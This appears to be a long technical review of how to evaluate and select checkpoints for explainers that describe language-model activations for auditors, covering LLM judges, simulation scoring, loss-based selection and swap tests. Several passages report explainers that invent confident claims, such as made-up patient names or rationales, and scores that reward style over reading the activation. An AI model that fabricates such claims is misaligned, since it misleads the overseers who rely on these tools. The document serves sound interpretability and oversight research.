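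In the e-ViL study, a model called RVT used little information from the image beyond object labels. Its explanations still scored 62.8 out of 100 on average, ahead of two other models at 59.2 and 60.1. Kayser and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2, which wrote RVT's explanations and can produce convincing text with little connection to the image. Although the raters could see the image, they judged whether each explanation justified the answer, so the study did not establish whether the explanations reflected how the model reached its answers.

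People who rate explanations of activations can read the source text but not the activation, so they could reject a faithful explanation. A rater would probably have marked the early mentions of a Russian speaker in the Opus 4.6 transcript as wrong, although those mentions helped the auditors find the faulty training data.

The question raters are asked also matters. Adiwardana and colleagues built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters called 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for the chatbot DialoGPT. When raters also judged specificity, the average of the two scores was 35% for the trivial bot and 51% for DialoGPT. A developer who asks only whether an explanation is accurate could similarly choose a checkpoint that writes "The user is asking a question" every time.

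Ratings of single texts also fail to detect a lack of variety. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, proposed HUSE, a measure that combines human ratings with the model's own probabilities. It estimates how often the best possible classifier would fail to tell the model's sentences from human ones, given each sentence's average rating and its probability under the model. A high error rate is good because it means the sentences are hard to tell apart. Bad writing lowers the error rate because people rate it poorly, and copying from the training data lowers it because a model that copies gives new human sentences a low probability.

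On summaries and small talk, HUSE detected a lack of variety that human ratings did not capture. The HUSE score fell when decoding methods improved quality by making text less varied.

HUSE could help a developer spot an explainer that uses the same stock sentences for many activations. But it would also penalise an explainer for always using the same correct wording, which an overseer wouldn't mind. And because it compares the explainer with the source of the references, it doesn't measure whether that source was right about the activation.

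### Language models as judges

LLM judges are language models that grade text by following written instructions. Unlike BLEU, a judge can detect that "Russian is probably this person's first language" agrees with the reference. In several recent tests, strong judges agreed with experts at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. These include tests on answers to legal questions (*Legal Research Bench*, 2026), research ideas (*InsightPro*, 2026) and reports by automated research systems (*The Alien Space of Science*, 2026).

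| Study | Material | Measure | Judge and experts | Among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Legal Research Bench* | 341 items from 45 answers | Cohen's kappa | 0.71–0.73 | 0.64 |
| *InsightPro* | 72 ideas | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 10 pairs of reports | Same verdict | 68% | 58% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. In the legal study, it measures agreement with the majority of three attorneys. The evidence from the research reports is weak because it includes only ten pairs, so the true figure for the judge could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80%.

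How closely automatic scores match expert scores depends heavily on which model is the judge. In *InsightPro*, the correlation with experts was 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra but 0.43 for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-6 Astra matched the experts' level of agreement with each other on five of the six qualities they scored. The exception was soundness, which was also the quality the experts agreed on least. This is worrying for a developer choosing an explainer, because soundness is the closest of the six to a measure of whether a claim is true.

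Language-model judges did worse in a study where the texts were explanations. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) had language models grade passages meant to explain the outcome of a human-rights case. The models reached only fair agreement with a legal expert, with a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 in most set-ups, and often disagreed with each other about the same document. The study used only 30 documents and older open models, so a current model might do better.

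A judge can also agree with humans on average and still be biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) sets out tests for eight judges, including whether a judge reverses its verdict when two answers swap places and whether it favours longer answers. A judge that favours length would reward an explainer for adding claims, true or not, and one that favours a confident style would reward an explainer for never expressing doubt. Activation oracles already tend not to express doubt. A developer can test for both biases by adding a sentence that contains no information to an explanation, or rewording it more confidently, and checking whether the grade goes up.

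Even a good judge needs clear and accurate reference labels. Li and colleagues had someone review 100 feature descriptions that their judge had given a score of zero. Only about 27% were ordinary mistakes by the explainer. In 43.5% of the cases the reference label was ambiguous or wrong, and in 11% the judge was at fault. In the other 18% or so, the feature was active so rarely that it was hard to describe.

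One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", but its reference label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The explainer correctly described the feature as responding to phrases that compare or contrast ideas, and the judge gave that description a zero because it disagreed with the label.

### Testing what an explanation predicts

Simulation scoring avoids the reference label by testing the description against the feature itself:

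1. A language model, the simulator, reads the description and a piece of text.
2. It predicts how active the feature will be at each token.
3. The developer runs the target model on the same text and records the feature's real activity.
4. The score is the correlation between the two series, averaged over many texts.

If $a(x,t)$ is the real activity at token $t$ of text $x$ and $\hat a(x,t,E)$ is the prediction from description $E$, the score is

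$$\text{Sim}(E) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{corr}_t\big(a(x,t),\ \hat a(x,t,E)\big)\big]$$

A simplified version of the "rather than" feature shows the calculation on one sentence:

| | She | drank | tea | rather | than | coffee | today | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "contrasts" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
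| Predicted from "hot drinks" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.40 |

"Hot drinks" is a plausible description for someone who reads only this sentence, but it predicts activity on the wrong words.

Li and colleagues scored their explainers both ways, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target model. All scores are out of 100. The last column gives scores for explanations of whole activations, which have no reference labels. The simulator predicts how strongly activations at other tokens point in the same direction.

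| Explainer | Judge, features | Simulator, features | Simulator, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (light fine-tuning) | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Reference labels | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The judge and the simulator rank the explainers differently. The judge scores the Instruct model highest, but that model's simulator score is significantly below the best. Llama-3.1-70B is level with the best on simulator score but significantly behind on judge score.

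In the last row, the reference labels score 43.3 with the simulator, below the best trained explainer. An explainer that reproduced every label word for word would get a perfect score from the judge and the lowest possible loss, and so the highest likelihood, on these labels. Yet it would predict the features' activity less well than the explainer in the first row.

The results also depend heavily on the test material. On features, Qwen3-8B beats the untrained model by 30 points according to the judge and by 4 according to the simulator. On whole activations, it scores less than half as much as the untrained model. A developer who tested only on features like those in training would have missed this weakness.

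Simulation scoring has its own weaknesses. The simulator is a language model that makes mistakes, and because Li and colleagues trained it on Neuronpedia labels, descriptions written in the same style may score higher. The score also tests only which texts activate a feature, so a description could score well without explaining how the feature affects what the model writes.

Other predictions can be checked by experiment, without a simulator. Li and colleagues trained explainers to predict whether the target model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint, and what the new answer would be. Running the target model without the hint shows whether the prediction was right. Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself, got both parts right 83% of the time, compared with 9% before training.

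Even with a reliable reference, the choice of score matters. The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, although it did in about half. The model still named the right final answer 35% of the time, getting 96% of the questions where the answer stayed the same but only 10% of those where it changed.

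## Experiments that chose checkpoints by loss and by generated text

To test how well loss identifies the best checkpoint, researchers save a model at intervals during training and score each checkpoint by both its loss and the text it generates. Several teams have done this with chat assistants, search agents and models that answer maths questions. They all fine-tuned language models on reference texts with the same kind of loss used to train explainers, though none trained an explainer. In most of these experiments, the checkpoint with the lowest loss wrote worse text than later checkpoints, but in one large study loss was a fair guide to text quality.

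### InstructGPT and LIMA

A well-known early case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with human-written responses, for 16 epochs (passes through the data). The loss on held-out responses began to rise after the first epoch, but people's ratings of the model's own responses kept improving with more training.

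So did the scores from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final checkpoint by that score. The reward model predicted people's preferences about as well as another person would have. Versions trained on the rankings of four groups of raters predicted the preferences of a fifth group about 70% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 73% of the time.

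*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same result with far less data. The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen responses. As training went on, perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, but so did the grades ChatGPT gave the model's responses. The team therefore ignored perplexity and picked checkpoints by hand from between epochs 5 and 10, using 50 held-out prompts.

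LIMA's comparison is weakened because its two measures used different material. It measured perplexity on Stack Exchange data, which supplied only 400 of the 1,000 training examples, and took the prompts for the graded responses from elsewhere. Some of the disagreement could reflect that difference rather than a fault in perplexity.

### Fifteen checkpoints from one run

Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Instruct-SkillMix*, avoided this problem by measuring loss and evaluating generated responses on the same examples. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 4,000 instructions with responses written by GPT-4-Turbo, and saved a checkpoint after each of 15 epochs. They computed each checkpoint's loss on 100 held-out examples and used the checkpoint to generate responses to the same 100 instructions. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each response with the reference.

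The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the checkpoint wins. Kaur and colleagues used a length-controlled version, which corrects for a judge's bias towards longer responses. They also tested every checkpoint on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public set of 805 instructions.

| Epoch | Held-out loss | Win rate, held-out (%) | Win rate, AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7 | 14.8 |
| 2 | **1.18** | 20.4 | 16.5 |
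| 3 | 1.19 | 27.8 | 22.9 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 28.2 | 26.2 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0 | 28.2 |
| 6 | 1.43 | 35.2 | 28.4 |
| 7 | 1.61 | 45.5 | 29.7 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 44.1 | 30.1 |
| 9 | 1.97 | 45.6 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 39.5 | 28.8 |
| 11 | 2.19 | **52.8** | 29.8 |
| 12 | 2.23 | 42.8 | 28.1 |
| 13 | 2.24 | 45.6 | 29.4 |
| 14 | 2.24 | 38.5 | 30.4 |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1 | **30.8** |

The loss is lowest at epoch 2 and nearly doubles by the end, which means the geometric mean probability of a reference token falls from 31% to 11%. Over the same epochs, the AlpacaEval win rate also nearly doubles. The loss probably rises because the model becomes overconfident after seeing the same 4,000 responses many times.

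Selection regret puts a number on each rule's mistake. If $Q(c)$ is the quality of checkpoint $c$ and a rule picks $c_r$, the regret is

$$\text{Regret} = \max_c Q(c) - Q(c_r)$$

With the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate as the measure of quality, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Epoch chosen | Win rate (%) | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest held-out loss | 2 | 16.5 | 14.3 |
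| Best judged responses to held-out instructions | 11 | 29.8 | 1.0 |
| Keep the last checkpoint | 15 | 30.8 | 0 |
| Pick an epoch at random | any | 26.9 on average | 3.9 on average |

The checkpoint with the lowest loss was the second-worst of the 15 on AlpacaEval, and a random choice would have scored ten points higher on average. The lowest-loss checkpoint also had the lowest length-controlled win rate on the 100 held-out instructions, so the change from held-out examples to AlpacaEval can't explain its poor result.

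The raw win rate, without the length correction, gives much the same picture. Regret is 16.4 points for the loss rule and 0.5 for both of the other fixed rules. (Kaur and colleagues call epoch 11's raw win rate the best, but their own table puts epoch 8 half a point ahead.)

Judging responses to 100 instructions was enough to separate early checkpoints from late ones, but not to rank the late ones or identify epoch 11 as special. Epoch 11's held-out win rate was 52.8%, well above its neighbours' 39.5% and 42.8%, but the three are within two points of each other on AlpacaEval. Epoch 14 had the lowest held-out score of the last nine epochs and the second-highest AlpacaEval score of all epochs. Picking at random from the last nine epochs would have given an average AlpacaEval score of 29.7%, practically the same as epoch 11's.

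The zero regret for the last checkpoint is also partly luck, because the win rates of those nine epochs span only 2.7 points, and the standard error of a win rate on 805 instructions is about 1.6 points.

GPT-4-Turbo both wrote the references and judged the responses, so a model that came to write more like GPT-4-Turbo might have scored better for that reason alone. The selected model did no better than the original Mistral-7B on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. It scored 58.4% against 58.6% on MMLU, a broad exam, and 36.5% against 38.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These results don't count against the method, since Kaur and colleagues didn't set out to teach new knowledge. But the 13-point gain over the lowest-loss checkpoint shows only that the judge rated the responses more highly. A developer choosing a checkpoint for an explainer would also need to know whether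 its claims had become more accurate.

### Search agents scored on correct answers

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) found a similar conflict when it scored answers by correctness instead of a judge's preferences. Its main experiments of this kind trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model could search an archived copy of Wikipedia up to four times before answering. A much larger Qwen model supplied one to four demonstrations for each of 1,000 training questions, and training lasted three, five or seven epochs.

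After every epoch, the researchers had the model attempt 3,000 development questions, kept separate from the final test. They also tracked its loss on the larger model's demonstrations for 818 other tasks. Eleven runs had a complete record of this loss. In ten of them, the first epoch had the lowest loss, but the best checkpoint on the development questions always came from epoch 3 or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered the score by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9.

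The seven-epoch runs show the pattern:

| Demonstrations per question | Accuracy after epoch 1 (%) | Best accuracy (%) | Accuracy after last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4 | 52.1 (epoch 6) | 51.8 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 51.8 (epoch 4) | 50.9 |
| 3 | 48.6 | 52.6 (epoch 7) | 52.6 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 53.9 (epoch 7) | 53.9 |

The best score in each run is slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same questions to pick the best checkpoint and to score it. Each score also has a margin of error of about ±1.8 points. That margin is too small to explain most of the gaps between the first epoch and the best one, but it could explain the gaps between later epochs. Across all 12 runs in the study's table, the last checkpoint scored an average of 0.3 points below the best, and never more than 1.2 points below.

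Exposure bias may have made loss less useful here, because a model working alone has to continue from its own bad searches. The study doesn't separate this effect from overconfidence.

### Comparing every rule with the last checkpoint

In both Instruct-SkillMix and the search-agent runs, keeping the last checkpoint would have worked about as well as evaluating every checkpoint and choosing the best. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) is a proper test of whether selection improves on keeping the last checkpoint. Its main analysis covers 60 runs that trained models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems. Each run made about three or nine passes through roughly 2,700 examples and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps.

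They compared four rules:

- Lowest loss keeps the checkpoint with the lowest NLL on held-out solutions.
- Generated accuracy has each checkpoint answer held-out questions and keeps the one with the most correct answers.
- Checkpoint agreement finds the most common answer to each question among all the run's checkpoints, then keeps the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. It needs no reference answers.
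- The last rule simply keeps the final checkpoint.

Chang and colleagues then measured accuracy on separate test questions. They repeated the comparison on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, using a procedure fixed in advance. In a third comparison, they reused 12 maths runs with a larger set of 1,024 validation questions. The table gives differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

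| Setting | Generated accuracy minus lowest loss | Lowest loss minus last | Generated accuracy minus last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 60 runs | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Commonsense, 12 runs | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Maths with more validation questions, 12 runs | +0.45 (−0.10 to 1.00) | −0.10 (−0.97 to 1.36) | +0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |

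Testing generated answers was clearly better than using loss in the first two settings, but it was not clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint in any setting. Checkpoint agreement gave similar results. On the 60 maths runs, it gained 0.85 points over loss and 0.15 over the last checkpoint, and the interval for the second gain again includes zero. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that two rules are equally good, but on the 60 runs it makes an average gain of more than about a third of a point over the last checkpoint unlikely.

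Across a slightly larger group of 75 runs, the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points, but the best one was hard to identify in advance. Chang and colleagues showed this by choosing the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions and then scoring it on the other half. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the first half but by only 0.05 on the second, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from picking a checkpoint that happened to suit the questions used to choose it.

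Selecting by generated accuracy on only 32 validation examples gave checkpoints that averaged 0.31 points below the last one across the 60 maths runs, although the interval for that difference also includes zero. With the full set of about 300 examples, the selected checkpoints scored about the same as the last one. The loss rule improved by only 0.05 points with more examples, because it was biased towards the wrong checkpoints and more data doesn't correct that bias.

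The last checkpoint is probably hard to beat partly because of the learning rate. In all three of these studies it fell towards zero by the end of training, so the last updates were small. Earlier checkpoints came from a stage when each update could still change the model a good deal. Block and colleagues' walking robots also became steadier when the learning rate fell faster.

If so, the last checkpoint is a safe default only when the developer has chosen a sensible training length and lowers the learning rate during training. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) report that when they held the learning rate constant at three times their recommended value, runs ended with a loss 1.7 to 5.0 nats per token above that of their best checkpoint. Those runs made a single pass through the data, so the model had no repeated examples to become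 overconfident about, and the rise almost certainly reflects real damage. A developer who kept the last checkpoint without checking the loss would have missed it.

### Runs in which loss ranked quality correctly

O'Neill and colleagues also provide the best evidence for choosing by loss. They fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four datasets from business customers. For each task, they had built an evaluation with the customer that included an LLM judge, and they also used this evaluation to make the training data. A model drafted an output, the evaluator graded it and explained what was wrong, and the model revised it until it passed. Every reference text therefore met the standard that the judge would later apply.

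Within a fixed combination of model, dataset and training recipe, lower loss went with higher judged quality. The Spearman rank correlation between loss and quality ranged from −0.38 to −0.88. But for the 15 Instruct-SkillMix checkpoints it was +0.77, so in that run higher loss went with better responses.

The correlations vary widely, from −0.38 to −0.88. If both measures were normally distributed, loss would correctly order a random pair of checkpoints about 63% of the time at the weakest correlation and 85% at the strongest. Even in favourable conditions, a developer relying on loss could often choose the worse of two similar checkpoints.

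The relationship did not carry over between model families, so a developer who builds one explainer on Qwen and another on Llama shouldn't use their losses to choose between them. Loss was also not useful for comparing datasets. The amount of text per example differed about twentyfold among the four datasets, and the dataset alone accounted for 56 to 87% of the variation in final loss.

O'Neill and colleagues also looked at repeated epochs, but their results differ from LIMA's. After about two epochs, validation loss rose, as in the earlier studies, but judged quality stopped improving. The models also became worse at following general instructions, so in this case the rise in loss was a reasonable signal to stop.

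### Choosing a checkpoint for further training

The checkpoint that writes the best text may not be the best one to train further. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on worked solutions to maths problems. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and measured accuracy on seven maths benchmarks before and after that stage.

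Accuracy before reinforcement learning was a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. For one set of Llama-3-8B models, it explained only 43% of the variation in the final results. One cause was repeated epochs of fine-tuning. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving for up to four epochs, but its results after reinforcement learning stopped improving at two. Fine-tuning raised a small Qwen3 model's accuracy well above the original model's, but more fine-tuning led to worse results after reinforcement learning. The choice of training examples had a similar effect. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved quickly at first but then gained less from reinforcement learning.

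Kang and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving over repeated epochs while held-out loss rose, and that a higher loss went with smaller gains later. They also used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, with a large $k$. Predictions based on held-out loss and pass@k were much better than those based on current accuracy, increasing the explained share of variation by up to 0.5. They suggest ruling out any model that has both a lower score and a higher loss than another candidate.

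This fits the earlier coverage results, in which more fine-tuning improved a model's first tries but made it less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. Later reinforcement learning on such a model has fewer successes to learn from.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a fine-tuned checkpoint they had chosen by the quality of its current responses. Kang and colleagues' result suggests that an earlier checkpoint with a lower loss might have been a better starting point. The result may not transfer, though, because Kang and colleagues based rewards on correct answers, while InstructGPT's rewards came from predicted human preferences.

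### What separates the cases

The studies differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison isolates the reason that loss worked in one and failed in another.

| Study | Training examples | Epochs | Measure of quality | Did lower loss mean better text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 13,000 | 16 | Human ratings, reward model | No, after epoch 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,000 | 15 | ChatGPT's grades | No |
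| Kaur and colleagues | 4,000 | 15 | GPT-4-Turbo's preferences | No, after epoch 2 |
| *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* | 1,000 to 4,000 | 3 to 7 | Correct answers | No, after about epoch 1 |
| Chang and colleagues | About 2,700 | About 3 or 9 | Correct answers | Often not, but the cost was small |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 5,000 in the main runs | 1 in the main runs | Judge built for the task | Yes, within one model, dataset and recipe |

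Repeated epochs are the most obvious difference. In every study where loss was misleading, the model trained on the same examples at least three times. During the first pass, a falling loss on held-out text usually means the model has learned something general. On later passes, it can become more confident in particular wordings while still getting better at choosing what to write.

Dataset size seems to matter mainly through the number of passes. InstructGPT had 13 times as many examples as LIMA, and its loss still started rising after one epoch. O'Neill and colleagues found that adding fresh examples lowered the loss but didn't raise the useful number of epochs above about two. In the search-agent study, more data did narrow the gap between the first epoch and the best one, from 5.2 to 6.7 points with one demonstration per question to at most 4.1 with two or more. However, the model also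 got more updates in its first epoch when it had more demonstrations, so that checkpoint was further along in training.

O'Neill and colleagues' models gained nothing from extra epochs while LIMA's did, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. The difference may be that O'Neill and colleagues' references had all passed the same evaluation that the judge later applied, so a model that imitated them closely would also score well. The prompts in LIMA and Instruct-SkillMix were open-ended, and a good response could differ from the reference in almost every word. The business tasks may also have been easier to master in one or two epochs. Telling these explanations apart would require varying the consistency of the references while holding the task and the number of epochs fixed.

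The loss rule's error also depends on how a study measures quality. It was 14.3 points on a judge's preferences and usually under 7 on correct answers. These figures come from different scales and tasks, but a judge responds to style as well as correctness, and style can keep changing long after a model has stopped getting more questions right.

Which experiment is most relevant to an explainer depends on how the developer trains it and how the checkpoint will be used. A single pass over a large set of short factual answers resembles O'Neill and colleagues' main runs, and loss may be a fair way to compare settings for one base model. Many passes over a few thousand model-written summaries is more like Instruct-SkillMix, where choosing by loss was worse than choosing at random. If the checkpoint is a warm start for reinforcement learning, as with a natural language autoencoder's verbalizer,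 Kang and colleagues' results are a reason to take a rising loss seriously even if the explanations seem to be improving.

All of these comparisons are limited because an explainer has only an activation to work from, whereas the chat and maths models could read the whole prompt and the search agents could look up what they didn't know. Extra epochs could therefore teach an explainer to write more convincing explanations without making it any better at reading the activation.

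## How an explainer can score well without reading the activation

An explainer's loss can fall because it reads the activation better, or because it has learned what reference explanations usually contain. Only better reading helps an overseer. A developer can't tell from the loss alone which has happened, so other measurements are needed.

### What the activation contributes

Let $Y$ be the reference text, $Q$ the question and $V$ the activation. The lowest expected loss per text that any explainer can reach is the entropy of $Y$ given both inputs, which splits into two terms:

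$$H(Y\mid Q,V) \;=\; H(Y\mid Q)\;-\;I(Y;V\mid Q)$$

$H(Y\mid Q)$ is the lowest loss possible for an explainer that receives only the question. The mutual information $I(Y;V\mid Q)$ is the amount by which the activation can reduce that loss, and it is the only one of the two quantities that is relevant to interpretation.

Suppose the question asks for the user's first language, and the answer is Russian, Polish, Spanish or Italian, equally often. Without the activation, the best possible loss is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. If the activation reveals only whether the language is Slavic, using it lowers the best possible loss by 0.69 nats, to 0.69.

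A real explainer's loss starts well above this floor. During training, the explainer can lower its loss as far as $H(Y\mid Q)$ without using the activation, just by learning how the references are worded and which answers are common. To lower it further, the explainer has to use the activation.

### A stylist with the lower loss

Suppose a blind baseline, which gets the question but no activation, has a loss of 1.20 nats per token on 40-token answers, or 48 nats per answer. Two explainers improve on it. One learns to get three content words from the activation, which raises the probability of each from 5% to 61% and cuts the loss by 7.5 nats per answer. The other learns only the dataset's phrasing, which raises the typical probability of the other 37 tokens from about 35% to 43% and cuts the loss by 8 nats.

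| Explainer | Loss per answer | Loss per token | Loss with a swapped activation | Increase from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline | 48.0 | 1.20 | 48.0 | 0 |
| Reader | 40.5 | 1.01 | 50.7 | 10.2 |
| Stylist | 40.0 | 1.00 | 40.0 | 0 |

A developer choosing by loss would keep the stylist, even though it doesn't read the activation. Comparing it with this blind baseline would mislead the developer further, because the 8-nat improvement would seem to come from information in the activation. A blind baseline trained on the same references for just as long would also reach 40 nats, so the apparent improvement would disappear.

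The last two columns show a test that needs no extra training. The developer rescores each explainer with an activation from another example with the same question. The stylist's loss stays the same, while the reader's rises by 10.2 nats. This rise overstates the 7.5 nats that the reader gained, because the reader now gives 61% probability to the wrong words and only about 2% to each right one. An overconfident explainer can therefore show a large increase in loss while extracting little information.

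*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a simple classifier that lowered its loss without learning anything useful. It was trained alongside a small language model to predict from an activation which of 512 chosen words were present. Most of the words were rare, so it scored well by always predicting "absent". If a word appears in 1% of texts, always giving it a probability of 1% gives an average loss of only 0.056 nats. Training had not made the words any easier for a separate classifier, fitted afterwards, to detect. Giving present and absent cases equal weight in the loss fixed the problem.

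### The gap between correct and randomised labels

A developer can also estimate the mutual information by training the explainer twice, once with each activation paired with its own reference text and once with the references shuffled so that each activation is paired with an unrelated text. The explainer can learn the style of the references in both runs, but the activation can help it only when the pairs are correct. With unlimited data and perfect training, the final loss would be $H(Y\mid V)$ for the correct pairs and $H(Y)$ for the shuffled pairs, and subtracting the first from the second would give $I(Y;V)$.

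Fraser-Taliente and colleagues maximised this gap when they chose how much to scale activations for the verbalizer. The activations and summaries are the same at every scale, so the true mutual information between them doesn't change. The scale affects how much of that information the verbalizer learns to use. The best scale was fairly stable across models, usually close to the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer, which is much larger than a typical word vector. The researchers suspect that a large vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers with little change and reaches the layers that can interpret it.

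The paper calls the measure imperfect because the scale also shifts the starting loss, so some of the difference between two scales may come from how far each run had to recover, not from how much it learned to read activations. The scale also wasn't adjusted again during reinforcement learning, although the verbalizer is sensitive to it.

The gap is also a limited guide to explanation quality because it measures information about the summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after reading the text. A verbalizer that recovered the text and summarised it would produce a wide gap, even if it extracted no information about how the target model processed the text.

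### Answers that the activation doesn't contain

For some questions, the mutual information is close to zero. Suppose the question is about a patient's name, the activation contains no information about it, and the training answers contain 100 equally common names. The explainer with the lowest loss gives each name a probability of 1%. When it writes an answer, it states one name, which is wrong 99% of the time.

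If the references always give a name, the score also penalizes an explainer for any probability it puts on "The activation doesn't show this." Putting half its probability on such a sentence would lower its score by another 0.69 nats per answer. Bauer and colleagues partly blamed LatentQA's hard-to-answer training questions for the oracles' vagueness, and they suspect that the same questions also reward guessing.

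Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tested three explainers on 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, using a single activation from the end of each summary. Two explainers answer questions directly. The third, an inverter, tries to reconstruct the source text without seeing the question, and a separate language model then answers from the reconstruction. Zhao and colleagues tested the inverter before and after preference training, which rewarded more useful reconstructions.

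| Method | Sex right | Age within two years | Name right | Name invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline | 70% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Activation oracle | 99% | 33% | 1% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 100% | 39% | 9% | 90% |
| Inverter, before preference training | 96% | 49% | 0% | 6% |
| Inverter, after preference training | 70% | 27% | 3% | 10% |

The activation oracle almost always got the patient's sex right, so it was clearly reading some information from the activation. It gave names just as readily, but nearly all of them were made up. An overseer who checked a few answers about sex and found them correct would have good reason to trust the names too.

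The inverter invented far fewer names, probably because nothing in its prompt asked for one. It seldom recovered the real name either, so its advantage comes from leaving names out. The 70% accuracy on sex in the last row only matches the blind baseline, which has no information about the patient.

A question can also give the explainer material for a false answer. If an auditor asks an activation oracle whether the target model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer based on the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA explanation is stronger evidence if it mentions Russian without being asked. They also found invented claims harder to recognise in their oracles' answers than in NLA explanations. When they asked one oracle about a reply on electronic locks, it made up a rationale about memorable brand names.

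NLA explanations still include claims about things that the activations don't contain. Dingeto trained some NLAs on artificial stories with known facts, where certain details could not have reached the activation. The verbalizers generated confident claims about every detail, but those about the missing details were right no more often than chance. The reconstruction reward doesn't prevent this, because a false detail doesn't lower the reward if the reconstructor ignores it. In a released NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing a specific claim to a false alternative noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of claims. This test misses many claims that do affect the reconstruction, so the true share is probably higher.

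### Text inversion

An explainer can use the activation and still reveal nothing new about the target model. In text inversion, it recovers the input text from the activation and answers from that text. This lowers the loss below $H(Y\mid Q)$, so the explainer passes a swap test, but the overseer usually has the text already.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether existing benchmarks could detect an explainer that scores well without reading the activation. Privileged information is what someone can learn from a model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs. They used a benchmark from earlier research, with questions such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA explainer built on Llama-3.1-8B got 64% right from the target model's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama, given the text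 and the question but no activations, also got 64%. With Ministral, another small open model, the copy given the text got 68% and the explainer got 61%.

They then showed that text inversion was a workable route to the same score:

1. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15.
2. They used it to reconstruct the benchmark's input texts.
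3. They gave each reconstruction, along with the question, to an ordinary Llama model.

Inversion averaged 64% correct across the six types of question, compared with 61% for the LatentQA explainer using the same layer. The benchmark can't rule out that LatentQA explainers work by inversion, though the experiment doesn't prove that they do. Activation oracles are trained directly on a similar task, since most of their training examples ask for the words just before or after an activation.

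Whether information is privileged depends on who is reading. A fixed target model computes its activations from the text, so in principle anyone with the text, the weights and unlimited computing power could work out everything the activations contain. In practice, an activation is useful when it contains something the reader couldn't infer from the text, or something that depends on the target's particular weights.

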